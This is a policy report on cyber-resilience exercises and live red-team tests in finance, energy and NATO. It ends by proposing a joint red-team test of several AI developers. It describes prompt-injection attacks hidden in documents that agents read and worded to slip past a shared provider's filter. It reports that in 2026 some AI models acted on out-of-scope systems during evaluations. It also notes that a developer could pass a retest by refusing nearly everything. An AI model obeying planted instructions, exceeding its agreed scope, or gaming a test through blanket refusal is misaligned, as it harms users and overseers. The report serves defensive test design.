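Quantum Dawn VII used a fictional supplier. This protects real companies from embarrassment, but it means the script determines who depends on what. Participants can learn how they would handle the loss of a supplier they know about, but they can't discover dependencies they have overlooked.

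Quantum Dawn VIII combined a Category 5 hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a company that runs financial market infrastructure, and a foreign state's cyber attack using a previously unknown flaw. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 100 institutions took part, according to SIFMA. Overlapping disasters are a good test of whether a firm has enough staff and can set priorities, but they make it harder to learn about any one dependency because a slow decision could have several causes.

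Most exercises need a controller to guess how the failed supplier would behave. Regulators in the Asia-Pacific region avoided this problem in November 2024 by including the cloud companies in a tabletop exercise about a severe cloud incident. Finextra's *APAC regulators conduct cloud crisis management exercise* reports that the two sides learned more about each other's response plans and discussed how supervisors might intervene. If a bank's plan assumes that the cloud company will restore banks first, for example, someone from the cloud company can say whether it would.

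Clearing houses have held an exercise that comes close to the simultaneous design, in which several systems face trouble at once. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade and completes it if one of them can't pay. When a member fails, the clearing house must find others to take over that member's trades, often by auction. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world simultaneously rehearsed the failure of one hypothetical member, and many of their real members took part (Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026)).

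The timing of the exercises matters because the clearing houses rely on many of the same banks to bid. Suppose a bank can take on £2 billion of trades, and five clearing houses each count on it for £1 billion. If they held their exercises on different days, the bank could bid in every auction and all five would conclude that their plans worked. If all five needed it on the same day, the bank would be £3 billion short. Businesses that all name the same AI developer as their backup have the same problem.

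### GridEx and the power companies

Every two years since 2011, North American power companies have taken part in GridEx, an exercise run by the information-sharing centre of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Over two days, hundreds of organisations respond to a common scenario of cyber and physical attacks, which planners at each company adapt to their own substations and control rooms. Participants do not touch the live grid. Senior executives and officials separately discuss a more extreme version of the scenario.

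Dividing the exercise in two separates decisions that need different kinds of authority. An engineer can decide whether to disconnect a damaged line, but deciding which cities get power first when there isn't enough is a political matter. Under American law, once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order power companies to take particular steps. The executives have discussed how such orders would work, including how one would reach a company whose communications had failed. An exercise for AI developers would have to establish whether any official could, for instance, decide which customers a developer that is still operating should serve first.

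GridEx has also involved telecoms and natural gas companies, because each industry needs the others in order to recover. Power companies coordinate repairs by telephone, for example, and telephone networks need electricity. An AI developer whose engineers use its own model to diagnose faults has a similar problem, since a fault may take the model offline.

### NATO's digital copies of national networks

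Cyber Coalition, NATO's annual cyber defence exercise, ran from 27 November to 4 December 2026. About 200 people directed it from a cyber range in Tallinn, Estonia, and most other participants connected from their own countries. The Irish Times (2026) reports that about 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner states took part. Other counts range from 1,300 (Fakti.bg, *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia*, 2026) to more than 2,000 (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Guerre hybride*, 2026), perhaps because some include only technical specialists.

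In 2026, national teams defended digital versions of their own countries instead of the imaginary ally they had defended in earlier years. NATO and national planners wrote broad storylines, which each country adapted to its own infrastructure. Ireland's team of more than 90 included soldiers, health service staff, lawyers and 18 people from the electricity company ESB. A red team of NATO hackers tried to steal data from a classified network, disable the power grid and interfere with satellite communications, while alarming headlines and false reports added to the pressure.

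A map in the control centre showed which countries' virtual power grids had gone down. One of Ireland's two teams lost control for 10 to 15 minutes, according to a senior member of the Irish contingent, and the other never did. Much of the rest of the map was red. A record like this with exact times would be close to the data needed to calculate a joint failure ratio.

The results would still be hard to compare. Because each country adapted the attack, a team that kept its grid running may have defended it better or may have faced an easier version. Ireland also chose to work on energy because ESB had sent its largest team yet. If other countries also chose subjects they were strong in, the exercise would make the alliance look better prepared than it is. Letting AI developers adapt a storyline to their own systems would make it more realistic, but organisers who wanted to count joint failures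 would need to keep some attacks identical for everyone.

The exercise did not use AI, partly because the planners were concerned about security and ethics, and this seriously limits what it can show. A NATO official told reporters that the time attackers take to exploit a flaw after discovering it, which could once be years, might shrink to hours or minutes. A team that takes 40 minutes to get permission to disconnect a system will look well organised against an attacker who needs two days, even though it would be too slow to stop one who needs ten minutes.

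NATO had included AI in a smaller exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in June. Over three days, teams defended a fictional state against cyber attacks and disinformation generated by AI. They protected the state's critical systems in two of three scenarios, according to an analysis by the American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cited by La Nouvelle Tribune.

### Rehearsals of AI incidents

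The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two tabletop exercises with AI companies in 2024. Participants in the first, in June, worked through an incident in a single AI-enabled system. The second, in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a data supplier, concerned an AI system in financial services. Officials and companies used both exercises to develop the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025.

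The playbook is a voluntary guide to sharing information. It lists whom a company should contact when it finds an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and what it should report, such as which model was involved and how the attacker got in. It also explains how CISA can pass the information on, using labels that specify how widely each recipient may share it. But it does not give anyone the authority to tell several developers to stop using a compromised software package, or to decide which of them should restore its service first.

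The playbook also relies on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress let lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. During the lapse, a company's lawyers would have had good reason to hesitate before approving a report, even if its security staff had rehearsed making one.

The incidents of 2026 partly tested how developers warn each other. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, but the disclosure came after the harm had happened. Neither of CISA's exercises covered an incident that affects several developers at once, and it is unclear whether developers have rehearsed one since the 2026 incidents.

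Business Quarter reported on 28 November 2026 that financial authorities had scheduled a December exercise on coordinating their responses to concurrent incidents involving frontier AI. By early December there was no public report that it had taken place. Working out whether the incidents are connected may be the hardest part of such an exercise. To test this, controllers could tell one authority that a bank's chatbot had failed and another that a different bank's fraud checks had stopped, then measure how long the authorities took to discover that both banks used the same model.

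The Bank of England already has a channel for exchanging some of this information. In July it launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which brings together financial firms that have access to advanced models, the regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. Business Quarter does not list AI developers among the members. If developers aren't represented, the forum's members could notice that several banks were having trouble with the same model but would have to ask its developer why.

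Firms running their own exercises can use the two scenarios of AI-assisted attacks that Breeden mentioned, which are in CMORG's Dynamic Scenario Library. The scenarios could help a bank test whether its staff would cope with a more capable attacker. They are less suited to rehearsing the loss of an AI service that the bank depends on, because in both the AI belongs to the attacker.

### Whether anyone acts on the lessons

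Organisers publish much more about what they plan to test than about what changes afterwards. In its findings from the 2018 exercise, the Bank of England said the sector had carried out the recommendations from the previous exercise, Markets Media reports. That is encouraging, but the organisers were judging their own programme. To check the claim, outsiders would need a list of the recommendations and evidence that each was carried out.

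Participants' confidence is an even weaker measure. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* reports that firms in Quantum Dawn VIII were confident in their resilience but that some did not fully understand risks to the whole system. In an exercise that the FCA held with the Ministry of Defence, about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence worked through a scenario with false satellite navigation signals, damaged undersea cables and a cyber attack on a station where cables come ashore. Here too, firms often did not appreciate how many dependencies they shared, such as communications networks and public databases (Mondaq's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026)).

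Firms still overlook shared dependencies after many years of exercises, which is worrying. One reason may be that exercise scenarios usually name the failed supplier, so participants practise responding to a dependency without having to find it. The participants also change between exercises, so it is hard to tell whether the same firms are repeating a mistake.

An example from public health shows more clearly that an exercise's recommendations can go unimplemented. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which produced 22 recommendations. According to evidence at the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, officials had completed only eight of them by June 2020, when a real pandemic was under way. Carrying out recommendations takes money and staff for years after an exercise ends.

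Repeating a task with a measurable result would provide better evidence. Each October, SIFMA coordinates a test in which American financial firms connect to exchanges and other market services from their backup sites. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Conducts Successful Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test* (2026) is a press release, so "successful" is the organiser's own verdict. But each firm's result is binary, connected or not, and can be compared with the previous year's. AI customers could run a similar test by switching to their backup developer on an agreed weekend every year.

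Real disruptions offer another check. During a Google Cloud outage on 20 October 2026, the same month as the British cloud exercise, customers of several banks reported problems, including Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut, according to King (2026) in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*. The authorities could compare how quickly services were restored at banks that had rehearsed such a failure and at banks that hadn't. They would need to allow for how much each bank used Google, and for the fact that the firms in these exercises tend to be the largest and best staffed.

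## Live attack tests on banks and their shared suppliers

Hardly anyone at a bank knows when a threat-led penetration test is under way, so the test shows how the bank would handle an attack on an ordinary working day better than a simulation exercise, where everyone knows the attack isn't real. Because these tests attack live systems and can do real damage, European and British authorities supervise them closely.

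### One test from start to finish

The standard European handbook is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming. A test that uses the full time allowed for each stage takes about 15 months, or longer if the authority is slow to check the reports.

| Stage | Time | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | The bank chooses what to test and hires the testers |
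| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks | An outside company studies the bank and its likely attackers |
| Attack plan | About 2 to 3 weeks | The testers turn the chosen scenarios into a plan |
| Covert attack | At least 12 weeks | The testers attack live systems |
| Reports and replay | Up to 10 weeks | Attackers and defenders compare what they did |
| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks | The bank explains how it will fix each weakness |

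The authority starts the test by writing to the bank. The bank then appoints a control team, a small group of senior staff who manage the test and keep it secret. Apart from them, only the bank's management board, the testers, the threat intelligence company and the authority know about it. The staff who defend the bank's systems, known as the blue team, learn about the test only after the attack is over.

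The control team lists the bank's critical functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm its finances or services, and chooses which to include in the test. The ECB considers ten functions a sensible maximum. For each system behind these functions, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers. In a payments system, the flag might be gaining the ability to change a payee's account number.

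The threat intelligence company studies the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's and revealing posts by employees, and works out which criminals or foreign states are most likely to attack. The bank chooses at least three of the scenarios the company proposes. Together, they must threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of data and the secrecy of information. At most one can depart from known threats, for example by using a technique nobody has seen yet.

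During the attack, the testers report at least weekly to the control team and to the authority's test manager. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an employee's login. This is reasonable because a real attacker may have months to prepare. But if the testers use that login to reach the payments system, the test shows how far an attacker with a stolen login could get, but not how hard it would be to steal one.

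The testers also work under restrictions that a real attacker would ignore. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the binding rules, forbids them to interrupt critical functions deliberately, destroy equipment without permission or attack systems outside the agreed scope. They can prove that they could stop the bank's payments, but they are not allowed to do it. A live test therefore gives good evidence of whether an attacker could cause an outage, but very little evidence of how the bank would cope with one.

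Sometimes the blue team notices the testers. The control team then has to stop its colleagues from calling the police or warning other banks, without telling them why, and propose a way to continue the test in secret. If the test can't stay secret, the testers and the blue team can work together openly as a last resort.

The control team can halt the test at any time if it might damage a system. Its members work for the bank, so they could use this power to avoid an embarrassing result. As a check on this, the test manager can refuse to recognise a test that the bank has not run properly. The bank may still continue the test for its own benefit, but it won't receive the certificate that authorities in other countries accept.

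After the attack, the testers have four weeks to describe what they did, and the blue team then writes down what it noticed at each step. The two sides replay the attack together from these records. They might find that a stolen password set off an alarm that nobody investigated. They also discuss what the testers could have done with more time. The test ends with a repair plan rather than a pass or fail grade. For each weakness, the bank's plan gives the cause, the remedy, the people responsible and the risk of not fixing it.

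### Who has to take part

DORA has legally required these tests in the EU since January 2025. The requirement normally covers the most important banks, clearing houses and securities depositories, and the largest payment firms, trading venues and insurers. A payment firm is included if it handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a firm whose failure would matter less than its size suggests, and can add other kinds of firms.

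The ECB is responsible for the tests of the largest banks in the euro area and has adopted TIBER-EU for them, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). These banks have to hire outside testers, while other firms may use their own staff for up to two tests in a row. TIBER-EU is guidance, and only DORA and the Commission's regulation are binding, according to the ECB's guide for banks (2025). But the regulation follows TIBER-EU so closely that the difference rarely matters in practice.

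Britain's CBEST, which began in 2014, works on the same principle. Its red teams simulate attackers that specialists consider plausible for a particular firm. CBEST covers the firms most important to the financial system. In 2024 the regulators introduced STAR-FS, which offers similar tests to a wider range of firms. They encourage firms to use STAR-FS, whereas EU law sets the frequency, minimum length and reporting deadlines of its tests. The British approach leaves more to the regulators' judgement and may make it easier for smaller firms to avoid a test.

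### Testing a supplier that several firms share

Banks often run critical functions on an outside supplier's computers. If 20 banks used one cloud provider and each tested it separately every three years, the provider would face about seven covert attacks a year, most of them probably meant to find the same flaws. European law allows two kinds of combined test. Joint tests are for firms in one corporate group that share systems or an in-house technology company. Pooled tests are for firms that share an outside supplier, which is closer to what a group of AI developers would need.

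Article 26 of DORA allows a pooled test when an ordinary one could be expected to harm the supplier's customers outside finance or expose their data. For example, a cloud provider might also serve hospitals that never agreed to a test. In such cases, the bank and the supplier can agree in writing that the supplier will hire the outside testers. One bank directs the test on behalf of the others.

This arrangement needs the supplier's consent, and it lets the supplier limit how much of its other customers' data the testers see. It also lets the supplier help choose who tests it, which creates a conflict of interest. The legal standards on testers' experience and independence reduce this problem but do not remove it, since a supplier could still pick the least aggressive of several qualified firms.

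The authorities of the participating firms jointly choose one firm to direct the test, and that firm's authority usually leads. The other authorities can observe or send their own test managers. Each firm keeps its own control team, assesses its own risks and normally completes every stage from scoping to repair plan. The directing firm also assesses the risks of involving several firms. At least one scenario must cover the supplier's own systems.

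Staff from the supplier can join a control team, where they could warn the others that a planned step might affect a hospital. The leader of the control team may suspend the test if it threatens to disrupt the supplier's services. However, the regulation has no explicit rule for what happens if one bank in a pool wants to stop and the other nine want to continue. Participants would need to settle that before the attack begins.

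The control team, the blue team and the test managers receive the testers' report. Under TIBER-EU, an authority that only observes the test gets at least the scope, the summary, the repair plan and the certificate. The rules don't entitle the supplier's other customers to any of these documents. Those customers may still benefit, because a supplier that fixes a flaw in a shared service usually fixes it for everyone. But if each customer has to install the repair or change a setting, those outside the pooled test might not know they need to act.

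It is unclear whether any group of firms has completed a pooled test under these rules, which came into force in July 2025. A test that started that month and took the full time allowed would have finished around October 2026. The rules don't require anyone to announce a completed test, and participants use code names, so one could easily take place without the public knowing.

The ECB advises authorities to limit the number of parties in a combined test, because each one adds meetings, documents and decisions. It also considers such a test worthwhile only if the participants' critical functions depend on the same systems, not just on the same supplier.

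Everyone in a combined TIBER-EU test uses the same testers and the same threat intelligence company. This makes the attack easier to control and the results easier to compare, but the whole pool then shares the testers' blind spots. British regulators worry about firms relying too heavily on one testing company and urge them to choose a different one for each CBEST assessment. A pool could also change its testers between tests.

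### What the British tests keep finding

The most detailed public results come from Britain. Before 2023, only the participating firms saw CBEST results, according to Linklaters (2023). The regulators now publish a summary of each year's tests without naming firms. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) explains that they also use the lessons to set their priorities for supervision.

The latest summary, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), covers 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run financial market infrastructure. It groups their weaknesses into five areas:

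- **Systems and data.** Some firms had unpatched or badly configured computers, or did not encrypt stored data properly.
- **Access.** Passwords were weak or stored as plain text, and some accounts had more powers than they needed.
- **Detection.** Poorly tuned alarms missed the early stages of an attack, and some firms did not inspect the traffic that left their networks.
- **Networks.** Too few barriers separated critical systems from the rest, including systems still in development.
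- **Staff.** Employees fell for fraudulent messages or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks did not check who was calling.

These are basic faults for some of the country's most important financial firms. The previous year's summary also found continued gaps in basic defences, as FIN (2024) reports. This suggests that the lessons of earlier tests have not spread through the sector as well as regulators hoped. It doesn't show that particular firms ignored their results, because the firms tested probably differed from year to year.

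The Bank counted 469 successful tactics in the 13 tests, an average of 36 per test. This number is hard to interpret because a red team that breaks in by many small steps will record more successes than one that finds one easy way in, and the summary doesn't give the number of failed attempts. It also doesn't show how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, so outsiders can't work out how often the same attack would have succeeded against several of them.

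The firms also rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and their scores were generally above target in all four areas assessed. The high scores don't contradict the red teams' findings, because a firm can be good at studying attackers and still manage passwords badly. But the scores are a reason to prefer an actual attack to a questionnaire when both measure the same thing.

Several of these weaknesses could let one attacker into many firms even if they share no supplier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of Scattered Spider, a criminal group that persuades helpdesk staff to reset passwords. A story that works on one bank's helpdesk may well work on another's, much as a jailbreak written for one AI model may work on others. A pooled test of the banks' cloud provider would not reveal this problem, and each bank needs to train its own helpdesk to fix it.

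### Attackers who use frontier AI

The threat is changing faster than the tests. In May 2026, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* warned that current models already exceed what a skilled human attacker could achieve, and work faster and at lower cost. UK Finance (2026) reports that the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS that would emphasise disruption at several firms at once and leave defenders less time to respond. This proposal is less definite than the Bank's plan for its 2027 stress test.

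Both proposed changes would be hard to fit into the present method. A red team can attack faster, but CBEST assesses one firm at a time, so it can't show how several firms would respond if they were all under attack. To find that out, the Bank would have to test several firms in the same period, run a pooled test of a supplier, or add a discussion exercise in which the tested firm assumes its rivals are in trouble too.

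The length of the tests is also a problem. Under the European timetable, a bank's repair plan is due about seven and a half months after the threat intelligence report. UK Finance cites evidence from the UK AI Security Institute that freely downloadable models may be only four to eight months behind the best ones. By the time a bank has planned its repairs, ordinary criminals might have abilities that only a few AI developers had when the testers chose their scenarios. The European rules partly allow for this by letting one scenario depart from known threats, which could feature a more capable AI attacker.

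AI could also change which weaknesses the testers find. According to UK Finance, Anthropic identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them, in 281 projects. Many of the rest may be false alarms or minor faults. Even so, a red team with similar AI tools could search the software that many banks share, which human testers might never examine in 12 weeks.

A red team that used AI agents to carry out the attack would need stricter controls than a human team. In the 2026 incidents, some models mistook out-of-scope systems for part of the exercise. An agent that did this on a bank's live network could do serious harm before the next weekly progress meeting.

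### How a shared weakness can go unnoticed

Most live tests attack one firm at a time, so a shared weakness is usually found only if someone compares the reports. The ECB's framework asks each national authority's team to look for threats and weaknesses that recur across its tests. The team may also send anonymous findings to a centre at the ECB that compiles a Europe-wide overview.

The comparison can work only if at least two tests find the same flaw. Suppose 13 firms all use a remote-access program with a hidden flaw, and each test has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that at least two tests will find it is 77%. If each test has only a 5% chance, that figure falls to 14%. In most years, the authority would then have one report of the flaw or none, and no reason to think that it affected other firms.

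Testers are less likely to find weaknesses that banks share when a bank also has basic ones. A red team that can log in with a password from a spreadsheet has little reason to spend weeks on the remote-access program. As banks improve their ordinary defences, testers may have to try harder routes, including those through suppliers. Attacks through a supplier were already among the most common scenarios in the 2025 British tests. But a scenario that assumes the supplier has been breached tests the bank's defences against an attack through the supplier and does not test the supplier's own security.

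Confidentiality can also make shared weaknesses harder to spot. An authority can ask for reports without sensitive details, such as the names and network addresses of machines. This protects the bank if someone steals the report, but it may also remove the clue that two banks have the same faulty equipment. The scoping document still names the supplier of every outsourced system in the test, so the authority could notice that two banks with similar findings use the same cloud provider. It might miss a shared software package.

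If the testers find a flaw in a widely used package in the first week of a 12-week attack, their written report could be 15 weeks away. The control team can start repairs earlier if the flaw is critical, but those repairs protect only the bank being tested. The authority's test manager should hear about the flaw at the next weekly meeting and is best placed to get a warning to others. The warning may need enough detail to persuade other banks to act, and that detail might reveal the test to the tested bank's staff. For a serious flaw, protecting the other banks should matter more than finishing the test in secret.

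Pooled tests avoid some of these problems because the firms and their authorities know from the start that the firms share a supplier. They still have to know which supplier to test, and a pooled test can find only the shared weaknesses within its scope.

### The danger of attacking several firms at once

According to the European rules, even a test of one bank can crash a live system or corrupt or expose data. Before the attack, the control team has to consider whether an accident could harm the financial system as well as the bank.

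An outage caused by a live test is likely to affect more banks if the target is a shared supplier. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of causing an outage. If testers attack ten banks separately, the most likely accident is an outage at one bank, while the other nine can still serve customers and send payments. If they attack a supplier that all ten depend on, there is a 1% chance that all ten will fail together. The average number of banks that fail is 0.1 in both cases, but ten simultaneous failures would do far more harm than ten spread over several years.

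The defenders can also cause damage, because they believe the attack is real. Banks that disconnected as a precaution could stop payments the attacker never touched, as in the Bank of England's 2024 stress test. In a pooled test, ten blue teams might notice the intruders within hours of one another. Their control teams could intervene, but a bank outside the pool that heard about the attack would have no control team to tell it that this was a test.

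Larger tests are harder to keep secret. If each control team has five members and each member has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, one team will keep it 95% of the time and ten teams only about 60% of the time. A leak would make every participant look better prepared than it is, because defenders who know about a test are more alert than usual. A real attack during the test is another danger, since ten control teams would have to work out quickly which intruders were testers.

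These are strong reasons not to cause simultaneous outages at live banks, but weaker reasons not to run a pooled test, because the testers only have to show that they could have disrupted the supplier. In a test with a small pool, they could attack the supplier's live systems and stop once they had reached the controls. The ECB's framework already allows participants to hold business continuity exercises after the attack, and the firms could use one to work out what each would have done if the testers had switched the service off.

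## Designing a joint test of several AI developers

Developers could build a joint test mostly from methods that banks, security researchers and organizers of model competitions already use. The table lists the closest precedent for each step. Everything in the last column is a proposal, as is combining the steps in one test.

| Step | Closest precedent | What a joint AI test would add |
|---|---|---|
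| Map dependencies | The EU's register of technology contracts | AI developers' own suppliers |
| Choose a common scenario | The Bank of England's stress tests | Attacks that every model can receive |
| Obtain consent | European rules for pooled tests | Agreement between rivals without a common regulator |
| Choose replicas or live systems | NATO's cyber range and TIBER-EU tests | Replicas of AI services and their shared supplier |
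| Fix stop rules | Control teams at European banks | One set of rules for several developers and a supplier |
| Run the attacks | Gray Swan's competitions | Identical attacks with shared components left in place |
| Compare results | Replays of winning attacks on other models | A way to trace joint failures to a model or a supplier |
| Disclose flaws | CERT/CC's work on software flaws | Notice to every affected developer at once |
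| Repair and retest | Repair plans after TIBER-EU tests | Repeated retests, because models behave unpredictably |

### Preparing the test

The organiser needs the map first to know whom to invite. Suppose it shows that developers A, B and C all serve customers through one inference provider, X, which screens incoming text with its own filter. The organiser can then write a scenario that all three might face. In it, an attacker hides instructions in documents that customers' AI agents read, and words some of the instructions to get past X's filter.

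Companies and public bodies have already run common scenarios together on a small scale. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024 that the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised with public bodies. In the first, 457 people signed up to attack three language models in scenarios from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One task was to make a meal planner give harmful advice. In the second, a team drawn from the 30 highest scorers attacked office software that four companies had volunteered. The third, run with a Singapore government agency, tested for bias in nine countries and languages. These exercises show that some companies will volunteer products for a test they don't control, but none of the exercises examined the suppliers behind the products.

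The organiser should choose the attacks and define failure before anyone sees a result. It could collect several thousand attacks, sort them by technique and draw 400 at random so that no technique dominates. Attacks tuned on one developer's model would make that developer look weaker than its rivals, so the collection should not be weighted towards attacks tuned on any one model. Only a completed action, such as sending an email to the attacker, should count as a failure. Uchibeke's payment experiment showed that counting an agent's request as a failure can be misleading.

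Each developer has to agree to the test, and so does X, whose other customers could suffer if something went wrong. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams adopt the formal rules of engagement that cyber red teams use. In a joint test, the rules would list the accounts, machines and hours in scope, the data testers may keep, and the people they must call if something breaks.

The testers can use live systems for some attacks and replicas for others. They could send hidden instructions to the live models through test accounts, as long as the agents' tools are all simulated so that no real email or payment goes out. They should use a replica for any attack that might stop X's service. A replica lacks any dependency its builders didn't know about, so testers should trust a failure on the replica more than a result of "no effect".

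X should be able to halt the whole test, and each developer should be able to halt attacks on its own models. Some stops should be automatic, for example when a tester's agent contacts an address outside the agreed list. Given the breaches during evaluations in 2026, someone other than the testing firm should also check the network connections before the first attack. The organiser should publish every stop and count the remaining attacks as untried, not as resisted. This would discourage developers from stopping the test to avoid a bad result.

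### Three developers and 400 attacks

Suppose A fails under 40 of the 400 attacks, B under 32 and C under 24. Their failure rates are 10%, 8% and 6%. If the failures were independent, the expected number of attacks that beat all three would be:

400 × 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.19

The testers see 12 joint failures, so the joint failure ratio is a little over 60. There could have been at most 24 joint failures, because C failed only 24 times.

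A customer who relies on C and keeps A and B as backups is less protected than the individual failure rates suggest. If the systems failed independently, fewer than 1% of the attacks that beat C would also beat both backups, but in this test half of them did.

Chance can't plausibly explain 12 triple failures if the 400 attacks are all different. But the 12 attacks that caused them might be rewordings of one trick. Counting those as a single attack leaves 389 distinct attacks. A fails under 29 of them, B under 21 and C under 13, and all three fail under one. If failures were independent, the expected number of triple failures would be 0.05, and at least one would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The organiser should therefore report how many distinct techniques the joint failures involve.

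Even with 12 distinct techniques, the testers wouldn't know why all three developers failed. The models may have learned the same bad behavior from similar training data, or X's filter may have let the same documents through to all of them. An AI judge may have mistaken harmless replies for failures, but people can rule that out by reading the 36 replies themselves. The other two explanations fit the count of 12 equally well, but the first would require changing three models and the second repairing one filter.

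### Separating the model from the provider

To find out which explanation is right, the testers could use a two-by-two design, which is common in experimental science. They would run two of the models, A and B, on both provider X and a second provider, Y, and test each of the four combinations with the same 400 attacks. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Failures out of 400 | On X | On Y |
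|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 22 |
| Model B | 32 | 14 |

Moving from X to Y removes 18 failures for each model, while A fails eight more times than B on either provider. The choice of provider therefore matters more than the choice of model. The testers can also check whether the provider affects both models equally:

(A on X − A on Y) − (B on X − B on Y) = 18 − 18 = 0

A result far from zero would mean the provider's effect depends on the model. For instance, X's filter might garble text in a way that causes errors in A but not in B.

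These totals don't show whether the same attacks beat both models, so the testers also need to compare the results attack by attack. Suppose 20 attacks beat both models on X, when about three would be expected to if the failures were independent. The next table shows what the testers might see if the weakness were mainly in the models or in X. The failure counts above would fit the right-hand column.

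| Attacks that beat both A and B | Weakness in the models | Weakness in provider X |
|---|---|---|
| Both on X | 20 | 20 |
| Both on Y | 19 | 2 |
| A on X, B on Y | 19 | 2 |
| A on Y, B on X | 18 | 3 |

The last two rows matter most to a customer who keeps a backup model on a different provider. If 19 of the 20 joint failures remain, the second provider still protects the customer against an outage at X but does almost nothing against these attacks.

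The design can mislead testers if X and Y share a component. A fault in inference software that both use would appear in all four combinations and look like a weakness of the models. The testers also need to confirm that both providers run the same version of each model, since a provider might use a compressed copy to save money. They should try each attack several times. Ten attempts at each attack per combination would take 16,000 runs. Running the attempts in random order would prevent an update halfway through the test from looking like a difference between providers.

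This comparison requires models that run on at least two providers, so a developer that serves a model only from its own machines would have to set up a second copy elsewhere to take part.

### Measuring how people respond

A joint test should also measure how quickly developers notice an attack and warn each other, and whether their customers can switch. Detection time runs from the first attack until a developer's staff recognise it as an attack. Time to warn runs from the first detection until each of the other developers receives a message it can act on. Suppose the three developers' results, counted from the first attack, are:

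| Developer | Detects the attack itself | Receives a warning from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | – |
| B | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| C | Not within 8 hours | 3 hours |

A took two hours and 40 minutes to warn the others. By then B had found the attack, but C would not have known about it without the warning. If A had sent the warning 30 minutes after detecting the attack, B would have learned of it 70 minutes sooner. The organiser should report C's result as "not within 8 hours" instead of leaving it out, because an average of only A's and B's times would make the group look faster than it was.

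The developers' security staff should not know about the test in advance. But if they believe the attack is real, their warnings could alarm customers and other companies. A small control team at each developer, like those in European bank tests, could intercept outgoing warnings, pass them only to the other participants and record the times.

Failover succeeds when the backup handles a request correctly and on time while under the same attack. Suppose customers send 1,000 requests to a backup model and 950 get a prompt reply, but in 70 of those replies the model follows a hidden instruction. An ordinary monitor would record 95% success, although the true figure is 88%.

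### How AI differs from finance

A single retest in which the attack fails proves little about whether a repair worked. A model may obey a hidden instruction once and ignore it on the next attempt, whereas an unpatched server will usually let in the same intruder every time. If an attack worked 10% of the time before a repair that changed nothing, the model would still pass ten retests in a row 35% of the time. The testers need 29 passes in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

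AI models can also take longer to repair than ordinary software, which engineers often fix with a small change to the code. Many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, according to Sinha and colleagues. They advise testers to treat such a weakness as a class, record specific attacks as members of that class, and be ready to allow more time before disclosure.

Developers and outside researchers disagree about how long repairs must take. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A new filter may be the quickest repair, but it can block legitimate users. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic tuned the safeguards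 on Claude Fable 5 to be cautious, knowing they would sometimes refuse harmless requests. A retest should therefore include harmless requests, or a developer could pass by refusing nearly everything.

Switching suppliers is a weaker defence in AI than in finance. Switching avoids the fault when a data centre fails, but a customer whose agent has read a poisoned document will probably send the same document to the backup model, which may have the same weakness.

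Deployers may not know exactly what they are using. Developers consulted for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) said that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user reached it. Most flaw-reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or other companies' products. In a joint test, the organiser could ask each deployer beforehand to name its model and suppliers, then compare the answers with the services that failed.

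European authorities can order a large bank to undergo a test, but no supervisor can compel every frontier developer to do so. The developers that volunteer may be those most confident of doing well, and a developer could withdraw when the early results look bad. Publishing the names of those that withdraw would discourage this, though it might also deter some from joining. Large customers could offer a better incentive by making participation a condition of their contracts.

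### Competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what rivals may agree with each other. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists joint safety testing among the kinds of cooperation that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation by foreign rivals because of antitrust concerns. Legal uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

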